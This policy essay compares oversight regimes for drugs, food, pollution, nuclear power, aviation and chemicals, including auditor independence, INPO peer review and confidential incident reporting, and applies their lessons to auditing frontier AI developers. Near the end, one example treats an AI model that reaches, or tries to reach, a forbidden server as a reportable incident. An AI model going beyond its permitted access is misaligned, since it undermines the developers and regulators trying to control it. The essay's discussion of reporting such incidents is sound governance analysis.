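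The FDA inspects drug factories at intervals that depend on risk, rather than stationing inspectors there permanently. By law, inspectors may enter at any reasonable time, read production and test records, and take samples. If a company delays or refuses an inspection, the law treats its drugs as "adulterated", which makes them illegal to sell.

At the end of a visit, FDA inspectors give the company a list of the problems they saw. The company normally has 15 working days to respond before the FDA decides whether to send a warning letter. In the letter, which is public, the FDA demands corrections, and it can also delay approval of new drugs from the same factory. If the company still doesn't make the corrections, the FDA can ask a court to seize the drugs or stop production.

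The FDA cannot force its way into a factory in India or China, and American courts cannot help it do so. It can instead issue an import alert, which allows border officials to detain the factory's products without testing them. The company must then show that it has fixed the problem. This gives the agency great leverage over a foreign company that needs American customers.

Acting on a failed inspection can also harm patients. In November 2022, FDA inspectors found torn-up quality records at an Intas factory in Gujarat, India. The company made about half of the American supply of cisplatin, a common cancer drug. It suspended production, and hospitals ran short the following year. A regulator needs alternative suppliers or penalties short of a shutdown to act on its inspectors' findings.

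The FDA's inspectors also have many manufacturers to cover. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, puts the number of foreign manufacturers supplying the US market at more than 4,800. In 2022, 58 percent of the makers of drugs for that market were overseas. *Drug Safety* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates agencies for Congress, found that foreign inspections had generally been declining since 2016, before the pandemic stopped most of them.

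*Challenges with FDA Inspections* reports that the FDA has sometimes announced foreign inspections up to 12 weeks ahead, giving factories time to hide problems or fix them temporarily. In the United States, the agency usually arrives without warning, and in May 2025 it said it would make more surprise visits abroad. Inspectors abroad have also relied on translators supplied by the company under inspection, and some told GAO that this raised doubts about the accuracy of what they heard.

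Surprise visits depend on having enough inspectors, and the FDA had 51 vacancies for drug factory inspectors in June 2024, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA’s inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged*. New food and drug inspectors can take two to three years to train, as GAO notes, so an agency cannot quickly replace those who leave. In March 2025 the health department proposed cutting the FDA's workforce by about 3,500 employees.

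### Two food plants that passed their audits

Large customers often require food companies to hire private auditors. The Peanut Corporation of America (PCA) sold peanuts and peanut paste from a plant in Blakely, Georgia, to the makers of many other foods. In March 2008 an auditor from AIB International, which PCA had hired, rated the plant "superior". Kellogg, which bought peanut paste for its crackers, relied on audits of this kind. *Salmonella* from PCA's products made 714 people ill in 2008 and 2009, and nine died.

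The auditor of the Peanut Corporation of America (PCA) specialized in fresh produce and did not know that peanuts could easily carry *Salmonella*. He had one day, and PCA knew he was coming. PCA already had laboratory results that would have alerted him. FDA investigators later found that the company had shipped products about a dozen times after they tested positive for *Salmonella*, sometimes once a second test came back negative. PCA's chief executive eventually received a 28-year prison sentence.

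Nestlé sent its own inspectors to Peanut Corporation of America plants in 2002 and 2006 and decided both times not to buy. The inspectors found poor controls against *Salmonella* on one visit and dozens of dead mice on the other. Nestlé had good reason to be strict, because the peanuts would have gone into its own products.

Government inspectors did no better than AIB. Georgia officials inspecting the plant for the FDA in 2008 found only minor faults. They did not see the laboratory results, which food companies had no general duty to show inspectors. The FDA obtained the results only after people had fallen ill, by invoking a bioterrorism law. An independent public inspector without a right to see the crucial records can be as badly informed as a private auditor.

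The second outbreak began at Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado. In July 2011 an auditor working for a subcontractor of PrimusLabs spent about four hours at its packing shed and gave it a score of 96 percent, another "superior" rating. Melons contaminated with *Listeria* then made 147 people ill, 33 of whom died.

The farm had recently replaced its washing equipment with a second-hand machine designed for potatoes and had stopped adding chlorine to the water. The auditor noted on the report that the wash contained no disinfectant, but the farm lost no points under the scoring system because FDA guidance recommended disinfectant without requiring it. In September, FDA investigators found *Listeria* in 13 of 39 samples from the shed.

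The audits failed for different reasons. AIB's auditor lacked time, expertise and the results that mattered. The auditor in Colorado saw the danger, but his checklist did not account for it, and making him more independent of the farm would not have changed the checklist.

### Accredited certification of foreign food

Congress passed the Food Safety Modernization Act in December 2010, after the peanut outbreak and before the one from melons. It created a voluntary scheme in which private auditors certify foreign food suppliers under several layers of supervision:

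1. The FDA recognises accreditation bodies, which can be private organisations or foreign government agencies.
2. An accreditation body checks the competence and independence of certifiers and accredits those that qualify. The FDA can withdraw an accreditation.
3. A foreign farm or factory hires one of these certifiers, which makes an unannounced visit and checks it against American food safety law.
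4. If the supplier passes, it gets a certificate for up to 12 months. The certifier must send the FDA its report within 45 days.

Importers can use the certificates to qualify for faster entry at the border, and the FDA can require one for a food it considers especially risky. A supplier can also buy a "consultative" audit for its own use, whose report the FDA does not normally receive. But in either kind of audit, the certifier must immediately tell the FDA about anything that could seriously endanger public health. If this duty had applied at Blakely, and the auditor had seen the test results, PCA could not have kept them secret.

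Under the scheme, the supplier chooses and pays its certifier. To limit the conflict of interest, the scheme bars auditors from owning a stake in the companies they audit and normally makes an individual auditor wait 13 months before returning to the same site. If a certified food causes a deadly outbreak, the FDA must withdraw the certifier's accreditation unless an investigation clears the certifier. This threat may make certifiers more careful, though outbreaks are rare and hard to trace.

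The scheme covers only foreign suppliers, so it would not have applied to PCA or Jensen Farms. The Act instead expanded the FDA's own powers over American plants, including access to their safety plan records. Few importers have joined the border programme, so there is little evidence of how well the accredited audits work.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to hire auditors comes from an experiment in India. Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their right to work as auditors, and a firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether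 different incentives would make the reports more accurate.

Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile mill, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000. The gap gave the researchers an early clue that many auditors were skipping some of the measurements.

The study covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years and left the others under the old system. The new rules had four parts:

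- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen but not where or when.
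- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

To calculate this pay, the researchers first scored each pollutant:

d = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of back-check readings

The standard deviation measures how widely readings vary, so dividing by it puts different pollutants on the same scale. If an auditor reported 140, the back-check found 200 and the standard deviation was 100, d would be −0.6. The researchers averaged the scores for water pollutants and for air pollutants separately, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average fee at 45,000.

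Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported that 93 percent of these factories met the legal limit, with 73 percent in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found only 19 percent in that band and 59 percent over the limit. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in 29 percent of readings.

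Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and still found higher reported pollution under the new rules, so the improvement was not simply due to more honest auditors. Some cheating continued, as auditors put 39 percent of soot and dust readings in the suspicious band, while the engineers found 14 percent there.

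Pollution also fell. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest ones. That pattern is consistent with the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the factories.

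Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts reinforce one another. For example, a factory could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated his readings, and back-checks would be weaker if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to win clients. Reporting improved further after the bonuses began, but that comparison was not randomised.

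More frequent inspection had much less effect. In a parallel experiment published in 2018, the same researchers had Gujarat's regulator visit some factories about twice as often. The extra visits uncovered more violations but led to few additional severe penalties, and pollution hardly changed. The regulator had already been directing its visits towards the worst polluters, whereas the researchers assigned the extra visits at random. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide.

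### Who audits the factory

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions, including child labour, wages and fire safety, at factories around the world that supplied large brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory, rather than the brand buying its goods, paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when a member of the audit team had been to the factory before, when the team had less training or experience, and when all its members were men.

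The finding on repeat visits supports rotating auditors, whereas the NRC now leaves residents in place for up to ten years.

A later study by the same researchers found that factories improved more over time when well-trained auditors announced their visits in advance. A manager who expects help may be more willing to discuss a problem. Surprise visits are better for catching fraud, so a regulator might use both, as in Gujarat, where back-checks accompanied scheduled audits.

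The auditors in these studies were not randomly assigned. Brands may have paid for audits at factories they already distrusted, which would also lead to more reported violations. Short, Toffel and Hugill tried to account for such differences. They could identify which auditors reported more problems, but they had no second measurement of factory conditions to check which auditors were right.

All these studies also concern harms that an auditor can observe directly, such as smoke from a chimney or a locked fire exit. Reactor meltdowns are so rare that a lenient auditor and a strict one may both never see one in their careers. Regulators can still check whether an auditor accurately recorded the state of a valve or the result of a test, but this doesn't show whether the valve or the test is the right thing to examine. For example, another auditor sent to Jensen Farms with the same checklist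 would probably have given it the same score.

### Choosing, paying and checking auditors

The evidence strongly favours not letting companies choose their own auditors. An AI regulator could assign auditors to developers at random and pay them from an industry-wide levy. The fee has to cover the full cost of an audit, or auditors will cut corners as they did in Gujarat. Random assignment also needs enough competent, interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but few organisations can examine a frontier AI model.

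*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI developers still have considerable influence over when outsiders assess them, what the assessment covers and what becomes public. It recommends standard contracts that prevent developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, alternatives to having developers pay their auditors, and a body with the power to discipline auditors. The results from Gujarat suggest that this body should repeat a random sample of the auditors' tests itself and publish how often the results differ.

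Repeating a test requires access to the same model version, settings and tools that the first auditor used. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems. A yearly visit, as in the food industry, would therefore miss many of these changes.

Resident inspectors are a better model for the largest developers. Placing two at each of 55 nuclear plants takes at least 110 people, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models. An AI inspector would have less need for an on-site office, because most of the evidence is on servers and in internal messages. She would need an employee's access to both, the right to question staff in private, specialist colleagues to consult, and an agency willing to penalise a developer for what she found.

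## Peer supervision and shared safety data

Companies in the same business can also inspect one another. American nuclear operators lend engineers to teams that grade other operators' plants, and airlines pool records of their own mistakes. Each industry has a regulator that can stop a company from operating, but people in the industry often learn of a problem before the regulator does. They are more willing to admit mistakes because much of what they tell one another stays confidential.

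### Why rivals would police one another

After the partial meltdown at one company's reactor at Three Mile Island, the NRC imposed new requirements on every nuclear operator, and public opposition to nuclear power grew. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) draws on well over 100 interviews to explain how the industry changed afterwards. The companies were hostages in the sense that an accident at a badly run plant could close even the best-run one, so each operator had reason to care how the others behaved.

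Suppose, using invented figures, that each of 66 nuclear sites has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident in a year. A company with one site has a 0.1 percent chance of causing an accident itself, but the chance of at least one accident across all the sites is 1 − 0.999⁶⁶, or about 6.4 percent. If any accident would close the whole industry, nearly all of the company's risk of closure comes from sites it does not run.

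Companies that share a danger may still fail to cooperate, because each would prefer the others to bear the cost. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that people who share a fishery or a forest can solve this problem by agreeing on rules and monitoring one another. Barnett and King, who study industry self-regulation, caution that researchers have not yet established whether her reasoning applies to modern industries.

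Nuclear power was unusually well suited to peer supervision. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* points out that the industry had only 26 operating companies in 2011, that their reactors were similar, and that all of them needed the government's permission to operate. In 1979 most operators were also local monopolies, so an engineer could help another company's plant without losing her employer any customers.

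### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island told the industry to set and police its own standards. In December 1979 the nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation funded by their dues. Its board consists almost entirely of their chief executives. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), it had about 360 staff and a budget of $81.6 million in 2007, and the industry lent it more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006.

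INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. The national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied these evaluations as a possible model for offshore drilling. Its chapter *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) describes how they work:

1. A team of about 20 people spends two weeks studying the plant's data. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies for this visit only.
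2. The team spends two weeks at the plant. Its members watch people work and test the operators in a control-room simulator.
3. The team writes its report and reviews it with INPO's president. The plant receives a grade from 1, for excellent, to 5, which means that its safety margin has shrunk substantially.
4. The company commits itself to specific corrections, and INPO later checks whether they worked.

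Once a year, INPO's president meets privately with the chief executives and reveals every plant's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 must explain why on the spot. Executives would find it harder to dismiss criticism from peers who run reactors than from a government inspector, whom they can write off as a bureaucrat who has never run one. About 40 percent of plants got a 1, and 10 to 15 percent got a 3 or 4. No plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

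If a company still resists, INPO can go to the company's board of directors and, as a last resort, suspend its membership. INPO has never had to suspend a member, but doing so would make it hard for the company to get insurance. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, reads INPO's evaluations for anything that might make a member uninsurable. The other operators own the insurer, so they would help pay for an accident at a badly run plant.

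INPO has no power to license or close a reactor. It meets the NRC four times a year to discuss general trends, and tells it about serious problems at particular plants. INPO encourages plants to let NRC staff read its evaluations on site, but keeps the grades from the public. Critics have accused the NRC of relying too heavily on the industry. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, a 1996 report by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official complaining in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself".

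After the Chernobyl disaster, operators around the world copied the idea and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989. It sends international teams to review plants. American plants get one of these reviews about every six years in place of an INPO evaluation.

### Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania was a test of how much peers could do about a company that ignored them. An INPO team found "clear evidence of declining performance" there in December 1984, according to the *Peach Bottom chronology* compiled by TMIA, a local watchdog group. A year later, INPO listed 431 shortcomings. In January 1986, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chairman of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, that standards were "unacceptably low" and warned that poor radiation controls might spread contamination beyond the site.

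The NRC was slower to see how serious the problem was. It fined the company $200,000 in June 1986, but its annual report that month still described the plant's staff as well qualified, with a positive attitude to safety. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping and playing video games on duty.

Philadelphia Electric then proposed a reorganisation. Pate wrote in January 1988 that it left the same ineffective managers in the key jobs. The company's president resigned the following month and its chairman retired in April. TMIA links both departures to INPO's criticism. The NRC let the plant restart a year later.

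INPO had recognised the decline more than two years before the NRC acted, but its private warnings achieved little while the plant was still running. After the shutdown, the company was spending $5 million a month on replacement electricity and could not expect to reopen until it convinced the NRC that it had changed. The NRC's order therefore put financial pressure on the company to act on INPO's blunt diagnosis of its management.

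The corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse in 2002 was a different kind of failure, because neither INPO nor the NRC recognised the danger in time. One of INPO's main jobs is to pass warnings from one plant to another. Two reactors had suffered similar corrosion in 1987, according to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of a task force's findings on Davis-Besse. The task force concluded that the NRC, the plant's owner and the rest of the industry had all failed to follow up earlier experience.

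INPO responded by making managers at every American plant discuss the case and assess their own attitudes to safety. In 2003 it also began specialist visits to look for acid corrosion. But these measures came after the near miss, and a second group of inspectors adds little protection if it overlooks the same evidence as the first.

### How much credit INPO deserves

American reactors have improved much since INPO began. In the early 1980s, a typical plant generated 63 percent of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. INPO reports that by 2007 the median output was above 91 percent, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' total radiation dose and their accident rate had both fallen to about a seventh of the earlier level.

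How much of this is due to INPO is unclear. Every American operator has belonged to it from the start, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Over the same period, the NRC tightened its rules and stationed inspectors at every plant, operators learned from experience, and several poorly performing plants closed for good, which raised the average.

Competition also played a part. From the late 1990s, many states deregulated their electricity markets, and a few large companies bought up reactors. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that these changes raised reactors' output by about 10 percent, mostly by making shutdowns shorter and less frequent. But high output doesn't prove that a reactor is safe, since Davis-Besse kept generating electricity while its reactor lid corroded.

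Peach Bottom is more direct evidence of INPO's contribution, since the dates show that INPO's inspectors saw the decline first. But one case cannot show how often that happens, and outsiders cannot check whether low grades usually precede trouble because INPO keeps its grades secret.

### Choosing safety measures from shared data

Airlines compete much harder than electricity companies did in 1979, but they cooperate on safety. In 1997 airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Its members agreed early on not to compete over safety, as Gizmodo's *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025) explains. They aimed to cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 80 percent in ten years.

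The team started with the kinds of accident that killed the most people, such as flying a sound aircraft into a hillside the pilots could not see. Specialists broke past accidents into chains of events and listed measures that might have interrupted each chain. They scored each measure on how well it would have worked, how sure they were of that, and how often the problem was likely to recur. They then considered cost and practicality, and the members agreed who would do what. Better ground-proximity alarms, for example, scored well, and the FAA made them compulsory on airliners.

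The FAA estimated that fatality risk had fallen by 83 percent by 2008. As with INPO, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from cooperation, because aircraft and air traffic control were getting better anyway. The FAA also turned some of the measures into binding rules, so compliance was not purely voluntary.

Since 2007 the team has been able to look for problems before they cause deaths. Airlines send flight-recorder data and staff reports to a shared system that a non-profit company runs for the FAA. An airline can compare itself with the industry average but cannot see a named rival's figures. The FAA has agreed not to use the data to punish anyone.

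The data are useful only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then searched existing records and found 15,214 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. The FAA had access to this information before the collision but had not moved the helicopter route.

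### Immunity for people who report mistakes

Many dangerous mistakes don't show up in flight recorder data, so airlines also need pilots to report their own. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the airline whose plane later crashed.

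The FAA set up a reporting system the following year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which took over the system in 1976, removes the names from each report and publishes the lessons. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, gives an example in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. Another radio call drowned out part of a controller's message, so he thought he had clearance to enter an area when the controller had told him to stay out. Nobody was hurt, but a similar misunderstanding could have led to a collision.

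A pilot who files a report gets two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use the report itself as evidence against her, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation in another way, for example from radar, it can still record a violation but will not fine her or suspend her licence, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that she was unfit to fly;
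- the FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- she sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of learning about it.

Many airlines also run their own reporting programmes with the FAA and the unions. A committee with one member each from the airline, the FAA and the union reviews every report and tries to reach consensus. It can send a pilot for retraining, but if it accepts her report, neither the airline nor the FAA punishes her. It rejects reports that involve crime, drugs or alcohol, deliberate falsehood or intentional disregard for safety. These programmes depend on trust between employers and staff. American Airlines' programme for pilots lapsed in 2008 because the company and the union could not agree on its protections against discipline.

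The immunity protects individuals who make honest mistakes. An airline cannot use it to avoid responsibility for a crash or for sending out an aircraft it knows to be unsafe.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's experience is less encouraging. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies feared new laws and public hostility, much as nuclear operators had after Three Mile Island. The Canadian industry launched the Responsible Care programme in 1985, and the main American trade association made it a condition of membership in 1988. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention.

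In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results of Responsible Care. They used the government's register of toxic releases to follow about 3,600 American chemical plants, belonging to some 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's releases with those expected for its size and line of business. Members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members.

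Companies were not randomly assigned to the programme, and members tended to be larger and better known, so other differences might explain some of the gap. But in a 2013 study using data up to 2001, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for such differences and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent.

The same two researchers found a very different result for accidents. Membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of more than two thirds. The shared-fate argument is a plausible explanation. An explosion makes the news, destroys the company's own equipment and frightens people living near other chemical plants, while slightly higher routine pollution does little harm to the company or its rivals.

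Responsible Care also lacked several of the things that gave INPO its influence:

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Every nuclear operator | Members of one trade association |
| **Who checks** | Teams that include other companies' staff | Mainly the company itself |
| **Who learns of a poor result** | All the chief executives | Often nobody outside the company |
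| **Strongest sanction** | Suspension, which threatens insurance | Expulsion from the association |
| **Government's role** | Licenses and inspects every reactor | Enforces pollution laws separately |

Neither organisation had used its strongest sanction. Executives of leading chemical companies did put pressure on laggards at industry meetings, according to *Changing Business as Usual*. But they had no independent grades identifying the laggards, and a company could leave the association and keep making chemicals. The American association began requiring outside certification only in the following decade.

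A weak programme may reduce the pressure to improve. Barnett and King found that after Responsible Care began, an accident at one chemical company hurt other chemical companies' share prices less than before. If investors treat membership as a sign of safety, companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without changing much.

### What secrecy protects

People are more willing to talk when what they say stays confidential. A plant manager who expects to read INPO's findings in a newspaper, or hear them from a lawyer suing the company, will tell its inspectors as little as possible. INPO's members agree to keep its evaluations out of lawsuits and not to use them for commercial advantage.

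Confidentiality keeps safety information from people who live near the plants. The NRC's 1986 annual report on Peach Bottom was much more favorable than the assessment INPO had given the company's chairman months before. In 1988 Pennsylvania's governor had to order the company and INPO to release their files, and the company appealed. The two sides settled in February 1989, nearly two years after the shutdown. In 2002 INPO warned that Davis-Besse's habit of putting production ahead of safety might be a wider problem, but the public found out only because somebody leaked the report to the *New York Times* (Ideastream Public Media, 2002).

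The regulator may also refuse to release the documents. An offshoot of Public Citizen sued the NRC for INPO reports it held. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally make them public. The judges accepted that INPO might otherwise stop sharing information with the agency. A regulator that wants to publish such material probably needs a legal power to demand it.

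NASA's system balances confidentiality and public access better than INPO's. It conceals who made a mistake but lets anyone search the reports, while INPO removes a plant's name from the lessons it circulates and still posts them on a members' website. But NASA's approach would be harder to apply to reactors or AI models, because there are so few that a technical description may identify the company. Where it would, the regulator should at least receive the full report, and the public should learn what the hazard is and whether the company has fixed it.

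### Applying these models to AI

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw four lessons from aviation and four from nuclear power. They argue that groups of AI developers can use their own expertise and money to deal with new risks without overburdening firms. They also think voluntary schemes should face scrutiny, and they address two of their seven recommendations to national regulators. But because they chose two industries in which cooperation had improved safety, their cases can show what a successful scheme looks like but not how often such schemes fail, so the comparison should also include Responsible Care.

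Peer inspection would be difficult to copy in AI. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Google could learn training methods valuable to her employer. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* raised similar concerns about trade secrets when the Deepwater Horizon commission recommended an INPO for oil companies, and added that cooperation among competitors invites antitrust suits. Staff of an independent institute could inspect instead, but developers would then learn much less from one another. It is also uncertain whether an accident at one AI developer would harm the others, as an accident at one nuclear plant harms all operators.

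Sharing incident reports is easier, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, already exchange some information about risks. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed a broader scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), in the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The alliance has more than 120 members, including Nvidia and Cisco, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reports that, under the draft, members would notify the exchange of a security incident within four business days and publish a preliminary account within 30 days, subject to security considerations.

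Accascina supports the idea but points out that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. The participating organisations would run SAFE, with governments as "non-controlling observers". He wants individual reports to stay confidential and the lessons to be public by default, with narrow exceptions. He also argues that the company involved should not be the sole judge of whether publication is safe.

The members would also have to agree on what to report. Airlines agree on what counts as a near miss. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) considers aviation's reporting rules as a model, but warns that people disagree more about what to measure in AI than about airworthiness. For example, a developer might count a model that reached a forbidden server as an incident but ignore one that tried and failed, even though the failed attempt could be just as informative to a safety researcher.

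Immunity is the most contentious part. A reader of Accascina's article doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the protection that pilots get. The reader argued that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray without a report from the pilot, whereas the public learns of an AI failure only when the developer discloses it. Pilots have a reason to report in exchange for immunity because they may be caught anyway. An AI regulator could create a similar incentive by protecting employees who promptly report honest mistakes and by giving its inspectors access to the developer's logs, where they could find mistakes that went unreported.

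## Sunset clauses, renewals and deadlines

Legislatures and agencies often put an end date on the powers that licensing depends on. Congress lets the FDA collect fees from drug companies for five years at a time, and the NRC first licenses a power reactor for up to 40 years. The effect of an end date depends on what ends and who can renew it:

| What ends | Example | Who can renew it | What happens if nobody does |
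|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Legal protection for companies that share data on cyberattacks | Congress | The protection ends |
| Power to collect fees | Drug review fees | Congress | The FDA loses the money, but new drugs still need its approval |
| Committee charter | Most federal advisory committees | Usually the agency | The committee stops work |
| Rule | The NRC's rule on aircraft crashes | NRC | The NRC stops enforcing it |
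| Licence | Permission to run a reactor | NRC | The reactor must shut down |

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless somebody renews it. A review clause only requires someone to study the law by a certain date, and the law stays in force even if the report is late or goes unread.

The effect of a deadline for deciding an application depends on what happens when the agency misses it. A new drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, even if the deadline has passed. But under American chemicals law before 2016, a company could normally start making a new chemical if the Environmental Protection Agency had not acted within 90 days.

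### Fees in exchange for speed

From the 1970s to the early 1990s, critics complained that the FDA took too long over drugs that it eventually approved. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992, companies pay fees that the FDA spends on reviewers, and in return the FDA promises to decide most applications by a set date. It usually aims to decide 90 percent of standard applications within ten months and 90 percent of urgent ones within six. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. No law obliges the FDA to meet these goals, but if it often missed them, Congress and industry might not renew the fees.

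The current agreement, PDUFA VII, ends on 30 September 2027. The FDA and industry have been working on its successor as follows:

1. The FDA held a public meeting in July 2025 to open the process.
2. It negotiated goals and fees with two trade associations, PhRMA and BIO, from November 2025 to May 2026. It consulted patient and consumer groups separately.
3. In August 2026 it published the resulting "commitment letter" and took public comments until 16 October.
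4. It must send a final version to Congress by 15 January 2027, as Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026) explains.
5. Congress decides the final terms and must pass a law before the current one ends, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

Fees from drug companies paid for about half of the FDA's reviews of new drugs in 2008. In recent years, they have covered about two thirds of the agency's work on human medicines, and fees from all industries have supplied nearly half of its total budget.

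This gives industry a regular chance to influence how its regulator works. FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page lists 57 negotiating sessions with industry between 4 November 2025 and 8 January 2026, and three meetings with other groups over roughly the same period. The last meeting with patient and consumer groups, in May, took half an hour. FDA staff used it to confirm that the negotiations had ended, according to the FDA (2026) minutes. Under Ayres and Braithwaite's tripartism, these groups would have taken part in the negotiations.

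The talks with industry covered the speed of reviews and the monitoring of drugs already on sale. But the letter cannot lower the legal standard for approval. The FDA also publishes minutes of the talks, so outsiders can see what each side asked for.

An approaching end date also attracts unrelated demands. The draft letter would halve the application fee for companies that run an early trial in the United States, and reserve the small-business waiver for American companies. BioCentury's *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants ‘America First’ on the table* (2025) predicted that the White House or Congress would use the renewal as leverage. In 2022, members of Congress tried to use the renewal to reform accelerated approval, the procedure the FDA had used for aducanumab. They could not agree in time, so Congress renewed the fees on the last day without most of the proposed additions and passed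 the reforms in December.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, tested whether the deadlines led to worse decisions. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Of the drugs approved just before a deadline, 14 percent later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, compared with 3 percent of the others.

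The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that FDA official Douglas Throckmorton objected that the vast majority of drugs win approval at or just before the deadline.

Carpenter admitted to missing four or five warnings but said the FDA's own records had also omitted some. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures as 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent of the 226 others. These percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few disputed warnings could noticeably change the result. The figures are also hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's objection, since only 88 of the 314 drugs fell within the two-month window. The two sides apparently classified approvals differently.

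Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, used more years of data and first examined the timing of approvals. For each month of review, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug it was still reviewing. For urgent drugs with a six-month deadline, that chance was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had fallen by a factor of nearly 12. When the 1997 renewal shortened the standard deadline from 12 months to ten, the peak in standard approvals moved from the twelfth month to the tenth. Neither peak existed before 1992, which is strong evidence that the deadlines affected when the FDA made its decisions.

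The evidence on safety is less settled. Carpenter and colleagues found that the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high, and the odds of a new black box warning 3.3 times as high, for drugs approved in the two months before a deadline. They suspect that reviewers rush the last stage, when they decide what the label should warn about and how doctors should manage the risks. Drugs with more complicated risks may instead take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often. The study took account of the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience, but these may not capture everything that makes a drug hard to judge.

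FDA researchers later examined more than 200 drugs and found that approval close to the deadline did not predict withdrawals or black box warnings, according to RAPS. Only 11 of those drugs had left the market for safety reasons, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. In a broader set of medicines that included biologics, safety problems were about 1.9 times as frequent after near-deadline approvals.

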